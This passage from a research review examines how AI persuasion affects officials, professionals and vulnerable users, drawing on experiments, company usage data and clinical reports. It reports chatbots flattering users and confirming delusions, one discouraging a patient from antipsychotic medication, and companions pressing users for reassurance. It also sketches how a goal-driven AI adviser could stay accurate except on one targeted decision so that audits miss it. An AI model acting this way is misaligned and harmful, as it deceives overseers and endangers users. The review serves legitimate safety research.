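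The model leaves out two other possibilities. Someone who has defended a policy for twenty years has more objections ready and more to lose by giving it up, so they may use their expertise to defend their old view. A busy professional may instead accept what the software recommends without weighing the evidence or using what they know.

### The same experiment on officials and the public

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people. The elites included current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The treatment effects on the two groups differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons from 26 studies, and in 19 (12%) after a correction for the number of tests.

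This is encouraging for using crowdworkers as a proxy for officials, but "not significantly different" is weak evidence of similarity when samples are small. For example, if a message moves the public by 10 points and officials by 5, a study with 50 officials and 500 members of the public in each of its treatment and control groups, and a standard deviation of 25 points, would detect the difference about one time in six. The rest of the time, the study would be counted as finding similar responses.

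Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 comparisons that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics or otherwise didn't belong, and merged similar ones from the same study. Elites and the public differed significantly in 21 (23%) of the remaining 90 comparisons after the correction. But only 28 of the treatments had clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 had clearly changed the elites', so the two groups may often have responded alike because the treatment affected neither.

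| Comparisons included | Elites and public differed significantly |
|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After exclusions and merging | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Treatment moved the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Treatment moved the elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The last figure is probably an overestimate. In a small sample, an effect usually reaches significance only if it is overestimated, so selecting treatments that clearly moved the elites also selects those where chance made the elites look unusual. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions in either direction. Still, the 12% is of little use for judging persuasion that works, such as an AI that moves people by 10 points. Their comparisons also use the absolute size of each gap, so they don't show whether officials moved more or less than the public.

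Kertzer's second analysis compared opinions, using surveys from 1975 to 2018 in which 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public answered the same questions. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after an adjustment for demographic traits. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), many of the gaps come from "basic compositional differences" and not from expertise in the subject. The blog's interpretation is that elites argue from their class and demographic biases.

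Even if demographic make-up explains most of the gap in opinions, reweighting a crowdworker sample by age, education and so on would not necessarily reproduce how officials respond to an AI. Two groups can hold the same opinion on a treaty even though one has many reasons for it and the other has never thought about the treaty before.

Some influences on politicians also have no counterpart in the public. In five experiments, Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, found local politicians, state legislators and ordinary people similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts. Crowdworkers don't share that last trait because they have no seat to lose.

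Officials can also be wrong about things that matter to their decisions but lie outside their expertise. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in seven paired surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The study is about misperception, but it suggests that someone who can't win an argument with a diplomat about a treaty might do better by misreporting what voters think of it.

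### Brazilian mayors and research evidence

The most informative experiments on people in power come from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national confederation that includes over 80% of the country's municipalities. Brazilian mayors manage schools, preventive health care and local taxes, and personally hold much of the authority over policy.

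In the first experiment, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, spent half an hour on a tablet during breaks at the confederation's conferences. They estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid lottery tickets for the result of a real trial, but the researchers set the price so that 80–90% got the result free whatever they bid. The officials offered 45 of their 100 tickets on average, worth very roughly $36.

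After seeing one trial result, the officials moved their estimates on average a little over a third of the way towards it ($k \approx 0.37$). Their average starting estimate was a gain of 0.42 standard deviations in test scores, so a hypothetical result of 0.12 would have lowered it to about 0.31. They moved less after a second result, about a quarter of the way towards it.

These changes are substantial and don't look like skilled defence of an old position. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed their views, and the one test of this pointed the other way. The officials could also judge quality to some extent. They gave larger trials more weight, but by a rough calculation far less than they should have. The Colombian trial had eleven times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so an ideal reasoner would have given it eleven times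 as much weight relative to prior belief, but the officials gave it 1.8 times as much.

The officials varied widely around the average. About 28% didn't change their answers, while 13% went past the trial's result and 15% moved away from it. Some of this variation is rounding, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, but the officials probably didn't all have the same $k$.

The second experiment measured a policy outcome. The researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention for newly elected or re-elected mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor explained that simple tax reminder letters work well, presented the trials behind the claim and handed out a summary. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later.

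About 32% of municipalities in the control group used some form of reminder. Attending the session raised that by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 21 points. The estimate hardly changed when it was based only on the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers.

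Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the average effect across everyone invited is about 4 points. But 38% is far higher than the 1.7% response rate of the chatbot campaign that texted American voters. The mayors were already at the convention, and the invitation came from an organisation they trusted, on a subject they cared about. An introduction like that removes most of the difficulty of getting people's attention.

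The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many residents can be affected by persuading a few officials. If the estimate is right, the sessions led about 34 municipalities to adopt the letters. With an average population of about 21,000, that means persuading 34 people in 45-minute sessions affected some 700,000 residents. Persuading that many voters through advertising would take far longer.

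The evidence may not have been what persuaded the mayors. Some may never have heard of the letters before, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a bare recommendation from the same organisers might have worked as well. Their design can't separate trust in an argument from trust in whoever presents it. This distinction matters a good deal for AI because a chatbot can produce an argument for anyone who asks but has to earn the standing of a national confederation.

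### Policy staff and good news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied less senior officials than the mayors and compared them with crowdworkers. Their 400 respondents came mostly from workshops and staff cafeterias at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers and mid-level staff in national governments. The rest were either researchers or aid-agency practitioners.

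Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme on school enrolment, then reassigned them after seeing two hypothetical study results. The researchers randomly placed one result 2 percentage points above or below each person's own estimate. The odds that someone moved more than halfway towards the new figures were about twice as high after good news as after bad news. This bias was smaller and uncertain among people whose answers best fitted the learning model. Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

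In a simulation with six typical studies, these habits lead someone to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, where an unbiased reader of the same studies would expect 4.1, and to feel surer of it. This happens with honest evidence. A persuader who chose which true studies to mention could presumably distort expectations further without making a false statement that a fact-checker could catch. Because of the bias, a test in which an AI argues only for programmes, or only against them, could also give a misleading estimate of how easily these people are persuaded.

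The comparison with crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk is close to what an AI persuasion researcher would want. When the news was bad, practitioners put 0.16 less weight on the new data than crowdworkers did, and researchers put 0.13 less. This fits the idea that knowledge protects against persuasion, as does the finding that people who said they knew the relevant studies well changed their views less. Policymakers put only 0.03 less weight on the data than crowdworkers did, although they had started out more certain than the researchers despite knowing less about the programmes.

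So crowdworkers look like a tolerable proxy for government staff but a poor one for specialists. The sample of policymakers was small, though, and the true gap could be as large as 0.2, which would make policymakers as resistant as the practitioners. Vivalt and Coville detected no significant difference in the biases between any of the professional groups and the crowdworkers. Expertise made people change their views less but did not make them noticeably better at discounting weak evidence, which is the skill that would help most against an AI with an agenda.

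At some workshops, respondents' changed beliefs also affected how they divided a very small real budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's split. Larger reported benefits raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 percentage points, and less precise results lowered it by 8.4 points.

### Experts who heard the arguments and stayed put

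The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100, first alone and then in teams that traded written arguments, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that few participants changed their minds. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

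A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

A mayor could shift a third of the way toward a single number after reading it, while these forecasters argued for months and barely changed their views. The difference must be partly due to the questions they were asked. A trial in Colombia measures roughly what a mayor wants to know, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction. The forecasters also heard arguments from both sides, and many had thought about the subject for years before anyone tried to change their minds, whereas most of the mayors had no settled view of reminder letters.

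The choice of test topic matters because an official probably responds like the forecasters on a policy they have publicly fought for, and like the mayors on an unfamiliar technology. An experiment that asked real ministers about their signature policies would make them look almost immune to persuasion. The tournament also matched forecasters with their peers, so it does not establish an upper limit on what a more skilful persuader could do.

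### Deferring to a tool

Professionals increasingly encounter AI as software that offers an answer without debating it. Experiments on this have usually studied doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all correct.

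The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so the 12-point gap combines harm from the errors with help that the first group never received. A third group working alone would have separated the two effects.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%, so experience reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it.

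The radiologists deferred to suggestions that came without arguments and served no one's interest. Persuasion by an agent with a goal is different, and so is the way to calculate its harm. Suppose a professional makes 1,000 decisions with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, and goes along with half of its errors. That produces 25 bad decisions, spread across the cases where the tool is weak. An agent trying to influence only one decision can give bad advice on that one and excellent advice on the other 999. If the professional goes along with its bad advice half the time, the agent has an even chance of getting the outcome it wants, and an audit would still find its advice 99.9% accurate.

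The agent's good record may also make the professional less likely to check. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's influence faded as people noticed its unreliability, but an adviser that misleads only once gives them no earlier errors to notice. Such an adviser can also answer objections, which a planted error can't. But if it argues too hard for one option, it may arouse suspicion that a bland recommendation would not.

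Studies of deference therefore measure how often professionals accept wrong advice that nobody defends, which is one part of the danger. To measure the rest, researchers would have to give professionals an assistant that was reliable for weeks and then secretly favored one side of one question. None of the experiments above does this with officials.

### The office around the official

All these experiments treat the target as one person making up their mind, but officials and their staff influence each other. In Brazil only the mayors attended the session, yet when interviewers called more than a year later, tax officials' beliefs had also become more accurate, presumably because the mayors had passed on the summary. Vivalt and Coville note that staff can influence senior policymakers too, who often lack the time to read research and rely on briefings from people like those in the sample.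 An AI might therefore influence a minister without talking to them, by persuading the person who writes the briefing.

Colleagues can also block a bad decision. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading a minister, and the decision then needs approval from a legal adviser and the finance ministry, each of which would approve it half the time. The chance of success falls to $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 7.5\%$. This assumes that the three offices judge independently. If they all draft their opinions with the same assistant, and it takes the same side each time, the chance could rise most of the way back to 30%. An experiment on isolated individuals can measure the 30%, but not how review by the other offices would change it. Brazilian mayors are unusual in having so few people who can overrule them.

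The stakes were also low, because reminder letters are cheap, offend hardly anyone, and bring in money that mayors want. Hjort and colleagues warn that changed beliefs may not lead so readily to policies that cost more or are politically sensitive. The experiments show that officials will act on advice that serves their interests. The threat model mostly concerns advice that goes against those interests, such as advice to approve an unsafe product, which could end a regulator's career.

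### Getting officials to take part

Senior people are hard to recruit, and how researchers approach them seems to matter a great deal. The lowest response rate here comes from Furnas and LaPira's survey of unelected American political elites, summarised in Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics*. The survey drew on a directory of people such as bureaucrats, judges, lobbyists and military officers.

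| People approached | Approach | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors (Hjort and colleagues) | In person, at conferences | 38% |
| Workshop attendees (Vivalt and Coville) | In person, during breaks | 31% |
| Past workshop attendees (Vivalt and Coville) | By email, for a video call | 10% |
| US political elites (Society Today) | Survey of people in a directory | 5% |

The rates for the two in-person groups partly reflect logistics, since the researchers had too few tablets or coffee breaks to include every volunteer. Self-selection is a bigger worry where the rate was 5%. In Brazil, younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to accept an invitation to the research session, and in the other experiment university-educated mayors gave research more weight while older ones gave it less. Volunteers may therefore be easier to persuade with evidence than colleagues who decline.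 This pattern is exploratory, and it could reverse for a persuader who uses flattery.

Low response rates make it hard to compare officials with the public reliably. With the standard deviation of 25 used earlier, researchers would need nearly 800 officials to reliably detect that an AI moves officials 5 points less than the public, even if the public sample were very large. At a 5% response rate, they would have to approach about 16,000 officials.

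### Retired officials, junior staff and students

A cheaper option is to test people who resemble officials. Each substitute preserves some of what might matter and loses the rest.

Retired officials keep their knowledge and many of their habits of judgement. They are also freer to take part, since a serving minister who was persuaded by a chatbot in an experiment might face press coverage. But they have no decision to make, no staff to consult and no post to lose. This makes them useful for testing whether knowledge protects against an AI's arguments, but poorly suited to testing whether fear for one's career does. Kertzer's collection grouped current and former officials together, so its headline figures don't show whether the two respond alike.

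Students of public policy or medicine have some of a senior professional's training but none of the experience. The mammography results suggest that testing students would overstate how often senior professionals accept bad advice, at least where practice teaches people to recognise errors. Tests on students can still give a cheap early warning, unless seniority brings less time to check advice or more confidence than knowledge, as it apparently did for some policymakers at the World Bank workshops.

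Junior and mid-level staff are the most useful of the three because they are often targets themselves. They write the briefings and work within the same rules and hierarchy as the people they serve, and researchers can reach them at training courses. Results from them apply directly to the risk that an AI shapes what a minister reads, but using those results to predict how the minister would respond in person also requires assuming that rank makes little difference.

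Researchers could check that assumption with the design used in the studies Kertzer collected, by running the same AI conversation on a large group of junior staff and a small group of their seniors. The topic should be one on which the AI demonstrably persuades the junior staff, or the comparison will repeat the problem Guntermann and Lenz found. About 200 senior officials would be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

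## Vulnerable users: clinical reports, usage data and trials

People in a mental health crisis are hard to test because an experiment that succeeded in manipulating them might leave them worse off. Most of the evidence about them therefore comes from companies' usage logs, doctors' reports on single patients, and long trials with people who were mostly well.

### What makes a user vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, health, isolation or circumstances make harmful influence more likely or more damaging. This definition doesn't specify whether such people are vulnerable in general, only during certain periods of their lives, or only to particular tactics. Whom researchers need to recruit depends on which of these is true.

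In the Belmont Report (1979), a founding document of American research ethics, a US government commission held that people with diminished autonomy are entitled to protection. It objected to studies that used the poor, the very sick and people in institutions because they were easily available. The commission accepted that a person's capacity to choose can vary over time, but the American regulations that followed attach extra safeguards to fixed groups (pregnant women, prisoners and children), and ethics boards find such labels easy to apply.

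The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that labelling groups as vulnerable is misleading. She describes vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove. A widower who is grieving, sleepless and alone has several layers, and a daughter who moves in may remove one. The label "over 65" would not distinguish him from a retired fraud investigator.

A third view is that vulnerability depends on both the person and the system. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that users' existing characteristics interact with chatbots' sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination (false output) to contribute to delusions. If so, a lonely person might be highly susceptible to a companion chatbot's pleas for reassurance but unmoved by a false investment tip. A trial with one chatbot would then identify only the people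 vulnerable to that chatbot.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act defines vulnerability by something close to labels. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The third ground leaves room for circumstances, but a temporary state of mind fits the list poorly. A man in his thirties having his first manic episode, for example, is neither young nor old, and EU law usually reserves "disability" for long-term impairments. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, but it concerns subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, so it may not cover flattery that nobody designed.

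Because of the harm condition, an ethical experiment also cannot establish that a practice is prohibited. It can show that a chatbot changes behaviour, but a regulator would need other evidence of harm.

Researchers who define vulnerability by a label, such as age, can recruit by that label, as the phishing trial with older volunteers did. Those who think vulnerability is a temporary state must test people while it lasts, which for a manic episode may be a few weeks. Those who think it depends on the fit between person and chatbot have to vary both.

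### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of warning sign appear in ChatGPT. The headcounts below assume 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. The first two headcounts come from the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

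| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would overstate the number of people. The message figure for suicide also counts implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and searched its traffic for matches. It warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method could alter the results considerably, and that it has to tolerate false positives to find enough real cases.

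At rates this low, false positives can make up a large share of flagged users. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags 4 of them along with 3 of the other 9,995. The detected rate would be 7 in 10,000, which is OpenAI's figure, but 3 of those 7 flags would be wrong.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly figure could range from 0.07%, if the same users show signs every week, to 3.6%, or about 29 million people, if different users do in each of the 52 weeks. The first pattern would suggest chronic illness and the second many short crises, and a company would need different safeguards for each.

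The rates also do not imply that ChatGPT makes anyone ill. A product used by a tenth of the world's population will have many ill users even if it is harmless. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is several times the share of users that OpenAI flagged.

The company also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across these areas. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, its automated grader judged 92% of the new model's responses acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good response is. All these figures measure propensity, meaning what the model writes, and don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

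### What Anthropic found in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a tool that summarises chats so that researchers need not read them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

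The ratings concern "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. The most common severe form, distortion of reality (for instance, Claude confirming a delusion), appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software.

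Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. They define vulnerability as a state, and its top level describes a user in acute crisis whose ability to make decisions is badly impaired. On their scale, a calm 15-year-old would be rated "none" and a bereaved surgeon "moderate" or worse, whereas a list based on age would roughly reverse that order.

More vulnerable users had more conversations with disempowerment potential, and in those conversations they more often showed signs of having been affected. This is consistent with vulnerability changing a chatbot's effect on users, but one model produced both ratings from the same transcript. A user's description of being hunted by secret agents may raise both the vulnerability score and the distortion score, whatever Claude replies.

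The accuracy check was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the level that matters most here.

In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because they saw each conversation in isolation, and a user who comes to harm may never return to report it.

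They also looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain it. New models, a change in who leaves ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot may have contributed.

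The figures don't show how the two companies rank, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who has ten conversations during a bad week counts once in OpenAI's figure and ten times in Anthropic's.

### Reports from clinics and courts

Doctors see what happened to the person, which usage data leave out. Shah and Morrin (2026) provide the fullest account, in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, because their patient gave them a transcript of his chat.

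The patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and discussed this at length with ChatGPT. It gave him some sober advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. When he asked what mania was, part of its answer was "You're not broken. You're expanding". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing advice from a chatbot. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and his care plan on the ward included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered after several weeks of treatment.

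Shah and Morrin call any contribution from the chatbot speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause. The patient's refusal of olanzapine looks like the clearest effect of the conversation, but even that is uncertain, because he stopped taking the same medicine against advice during a later hospital stay, after he had agreed to avoid chatbots.

In other cases, the order of events helps show whether the chatbot could have contributed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose AI use escalated until he spent most evenings alone with it. He had been diagnosed with psychosis before this escalation, so it cannot have started his illness, though it may have prolonged it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log, thousands of messages long, began three months before she arrived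 at hospital. The bot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. This timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but she also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

Psychiatric cases involving chatbots do not all concern persuasion in the same sense. Shah and Morrin mention an earlier patient who became psychotic after swallowing bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is toxic, and a mentally stable person who followed the advice could also have fallen ill.

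The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* draws on a growing body of media reports and notes that "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. In these reports, the user often moves from practical questions to personal ones, then enters a loop in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the user's belief. Journalists may favour cases like these, so the pattern could be less typical than it looks.

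Court cases need similar caution. The Australian Psychological Society reports that the family of an American high school student is suing over his suicide and alleges that ChatGPT guided him towards it. The allegation is unproven. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over complete logs, which doctors rarely see, but a verdict would settle responsibility for one death without showing how often such deaths occur.

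All these reports lack a denominator, so they are nearly useless for estimating how often chatbots make anyone ill. Psychosis begins in very roughly one person in 4,000 each year. Among 800 million users, about 200,000 would develop it in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have been talking to one. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 more cases, and a doctor could not tell which patients those were. The reports are still good evidence that a chatbot can endorse a delusion and argue against treatment.

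### Trials that last for weeks

Random assignment can separate a chatbot's effect from coincidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that enrolled 2,539 American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

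Average loneliness fell slightly, and so did socialising with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The differences were also small. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale of emotional dependence.

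The trial could provide little evidence about severe harm. Participants spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT on average, and the heaviest user spent less than 28. Any adult fluent in English could enroll, but 61% of those enrolled were missing from the final analysis. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running or failed to complete a main survey within 72 hours of receiving it. A person in crisis would probably do both, so such rules can exclude the people at most risk even from a trial that doesn't screen for mental health.

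In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) kept far more of their participants and controlled the chatbot more precisely. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Its settings ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and eager for a relationship), and the team assigned each of 2,028 British adults to a setting. Participants talked to the model about either emotional matters or politics for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

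At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

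Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the model less but miss it more, which they treat as a sign of forming dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants. One more person showed it for every 23 assigned to relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding versions. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political ones with a relationship-avoiding model, one more person showed it for every 11. These are large effects for a month of short chats. But the pattern is only the direction in which someone's ratings moved, not a clinical condition, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

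Some people use companion apps for much longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The study statistically corrected for the 63% who dropped out, but it didn't assign anyone to use the app, so unhappiness may have come first.

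Some users describe benefits. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people already in mental health treatment said that AI partners helped them between therapy sessions, and one said hers helped her take her medication. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Of these, 71% mentioned no harm, 9.5% mentioned emotional dependency or addiction, and 4.6% mentioned confusion about reality. These figures may understate harm, because happy users are more likely to join such a community and people deep in a delusion don't report being confused.

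### Manipulation without a manipulator

Akbulut and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is deliberate. Much of the harm in the clinical reports doesn't obviously fit this definition, because the user already held the belief and the chatbot agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where reality distortion came mostly from sycophantic validation and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought confirmation, received it, and built on it, often over dozens of exchanges.

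Training can encourage this without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on people's ratings of responses, and users approved more often than average of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also approved more often than average of conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Kirk and colleagues found that turning their dial from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trial, raised sycophancy scores from 37% to 89%, so a company that wants only a friendlier product may also get a more sycophantic one. The evidence on current training is mixed, however. When Sharma and colleagues repeatedly selected the responses that one of Anthropic's rating models preferred, disempowering responses did not become much more or less common.

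Companion apps are harder to classify. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions often expressed needs of their own, which made them feel responsible for the companion's feelings and reluctant to leave. One companion constantly asked for reassurance that its user loved it. A company might have designed this behavior to keep customers, or a model might have learned it from romantic fiction, and interviews with users can't show which. The difference may not matter much under Article 5(1)(b), which can apply because of a system's effect even if the effect wasn't intended.

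Deliberate manipulation and reinforcement of existing beliefs need different tests. In the usual experiment, which suits deliberate manipulation, researchers give the model a goal and see whether the participant moves towards it. To test for reinforcement, they would give the model no goal, recruit people who already hold a doubtful belief, and see whether that belief strengthens more than it does in a comparison group. A model that argues poorly could pass the first test and still fail the second because it never disputes what users believe.

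### Why the people most at risk go unmeasured

The case against testing vulnerable users directly has four premises:

1. Some people face a much higher risk of serious harm from a manipulative or over-agreeable chatbot.
2. Results from people at ordinary risk don't reveal how large that harm is.
3. To measure it, researchers would have to expose high-risk people to such a chatbot.
4. It is wrong to expose people to foreseeable serious harm for the sake of research, especially if illness impairs their ability to consent or to stop.

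If all four hold, nobody may measure the harm. Companies can still release the chatbot to everyone, including people an ethics board would have protected from it.

The first premise is plausible but rests on the weak evidence above, so ethics boards exclude people because of a danger whose size nobody has measured. The second premise follows from the lack of overlap and from the fact that averages hide large effects on a few people. The fourth premise is the hardest to give up. But the Belmont commission asked that the benefits of research, as well as its burdens, be shared fairly, and people whom researchers always exclude end up using products that nobody has tested on anyone like them.

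The third premise is the weakest, because an experiment can also reduce people's exposure to a risk. Many high-risk people already use chatbots. Researchers could randomly give some of them a safer version and let the others keep the current one, which would expose nobody to a new danger. The difference in outcomes would measure how much more harm the current version does than the safer one. Keeping the comparison group on a version that the company believes is worse is hard to defend for long, but an update released in stages creates such a group anyway.

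Such a trial would have to be large. If 1% of high-risk users had a crisis in a given month with the existing version and 0.7% did with the safer one, detecting the difference reliably would take about 15,000 people in each group. Only the companies can reach that many of these users, and they would still need valid consent and a way to learn who had a crisis.

### Safer ways to learn something

Researchers could give the chatbot a benign goal, based on the participant who credited her AI partner with helping her take her medication. The chatbot would encourage people with a history of mania to keep taking prescribed medicine, and researchers would compare its effect on them with its effect on people who take medicine for something else. This would test influence over the same kind of decision that Shah and Morrin's patient made, but in a helpful direction. The test could easily understate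 the danger, because people in a manic state often already want to refuse treatment, so persuading them to stop their medicine is easier than persuading them to continue.

Recovered patients can consent, and they can describe experiences that don't appear in chat logs. Shah and Morrin's patient recalled believing that he was thinking more clearly than ever. He also tried the same prompt on a different model and got advice to see a doctor. Researchers could do this systematically by running donated transcripts through each new model, and the only risk would be the distress of rereading them. But if vulnerability is a state, recovered patients are no longer in it, so their reactions to a manipulative chatbot would be a poor guide to how they would have reacted when they were ill. An experiment might also bring on a relapse.

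Researchers could study people who are still ill if clinicians were in charge. A psychiatric team could enrol patients who already use chatbots, watch for deterioration and stop the study early if necessary. But a supervised study would probably underestimate the harm to people on their own, because a patient who sees a nurse every day still has support. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in which users relied heavily on Claude, and about a quarter involved someone whose other support had collapsed. Some patients also cannot give valid consent while they are most ill.

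Graded exposure is modelled on drug trials, in which doctors start with a low dose and increase it only if nothing goes wrong. Kirk and colleagues showed that researchers can vary a chatbot's warmth like a dose. Participants could press a button to end a conversation and report harm, but used it only for technical faults. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the warmth seems to have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.3, fairly near the peak. So a researcher who found little attachment at the highest setting could not conclude that milder ones were safe. The dose also depends on length of use, and four weeks of short chats is a low dose.

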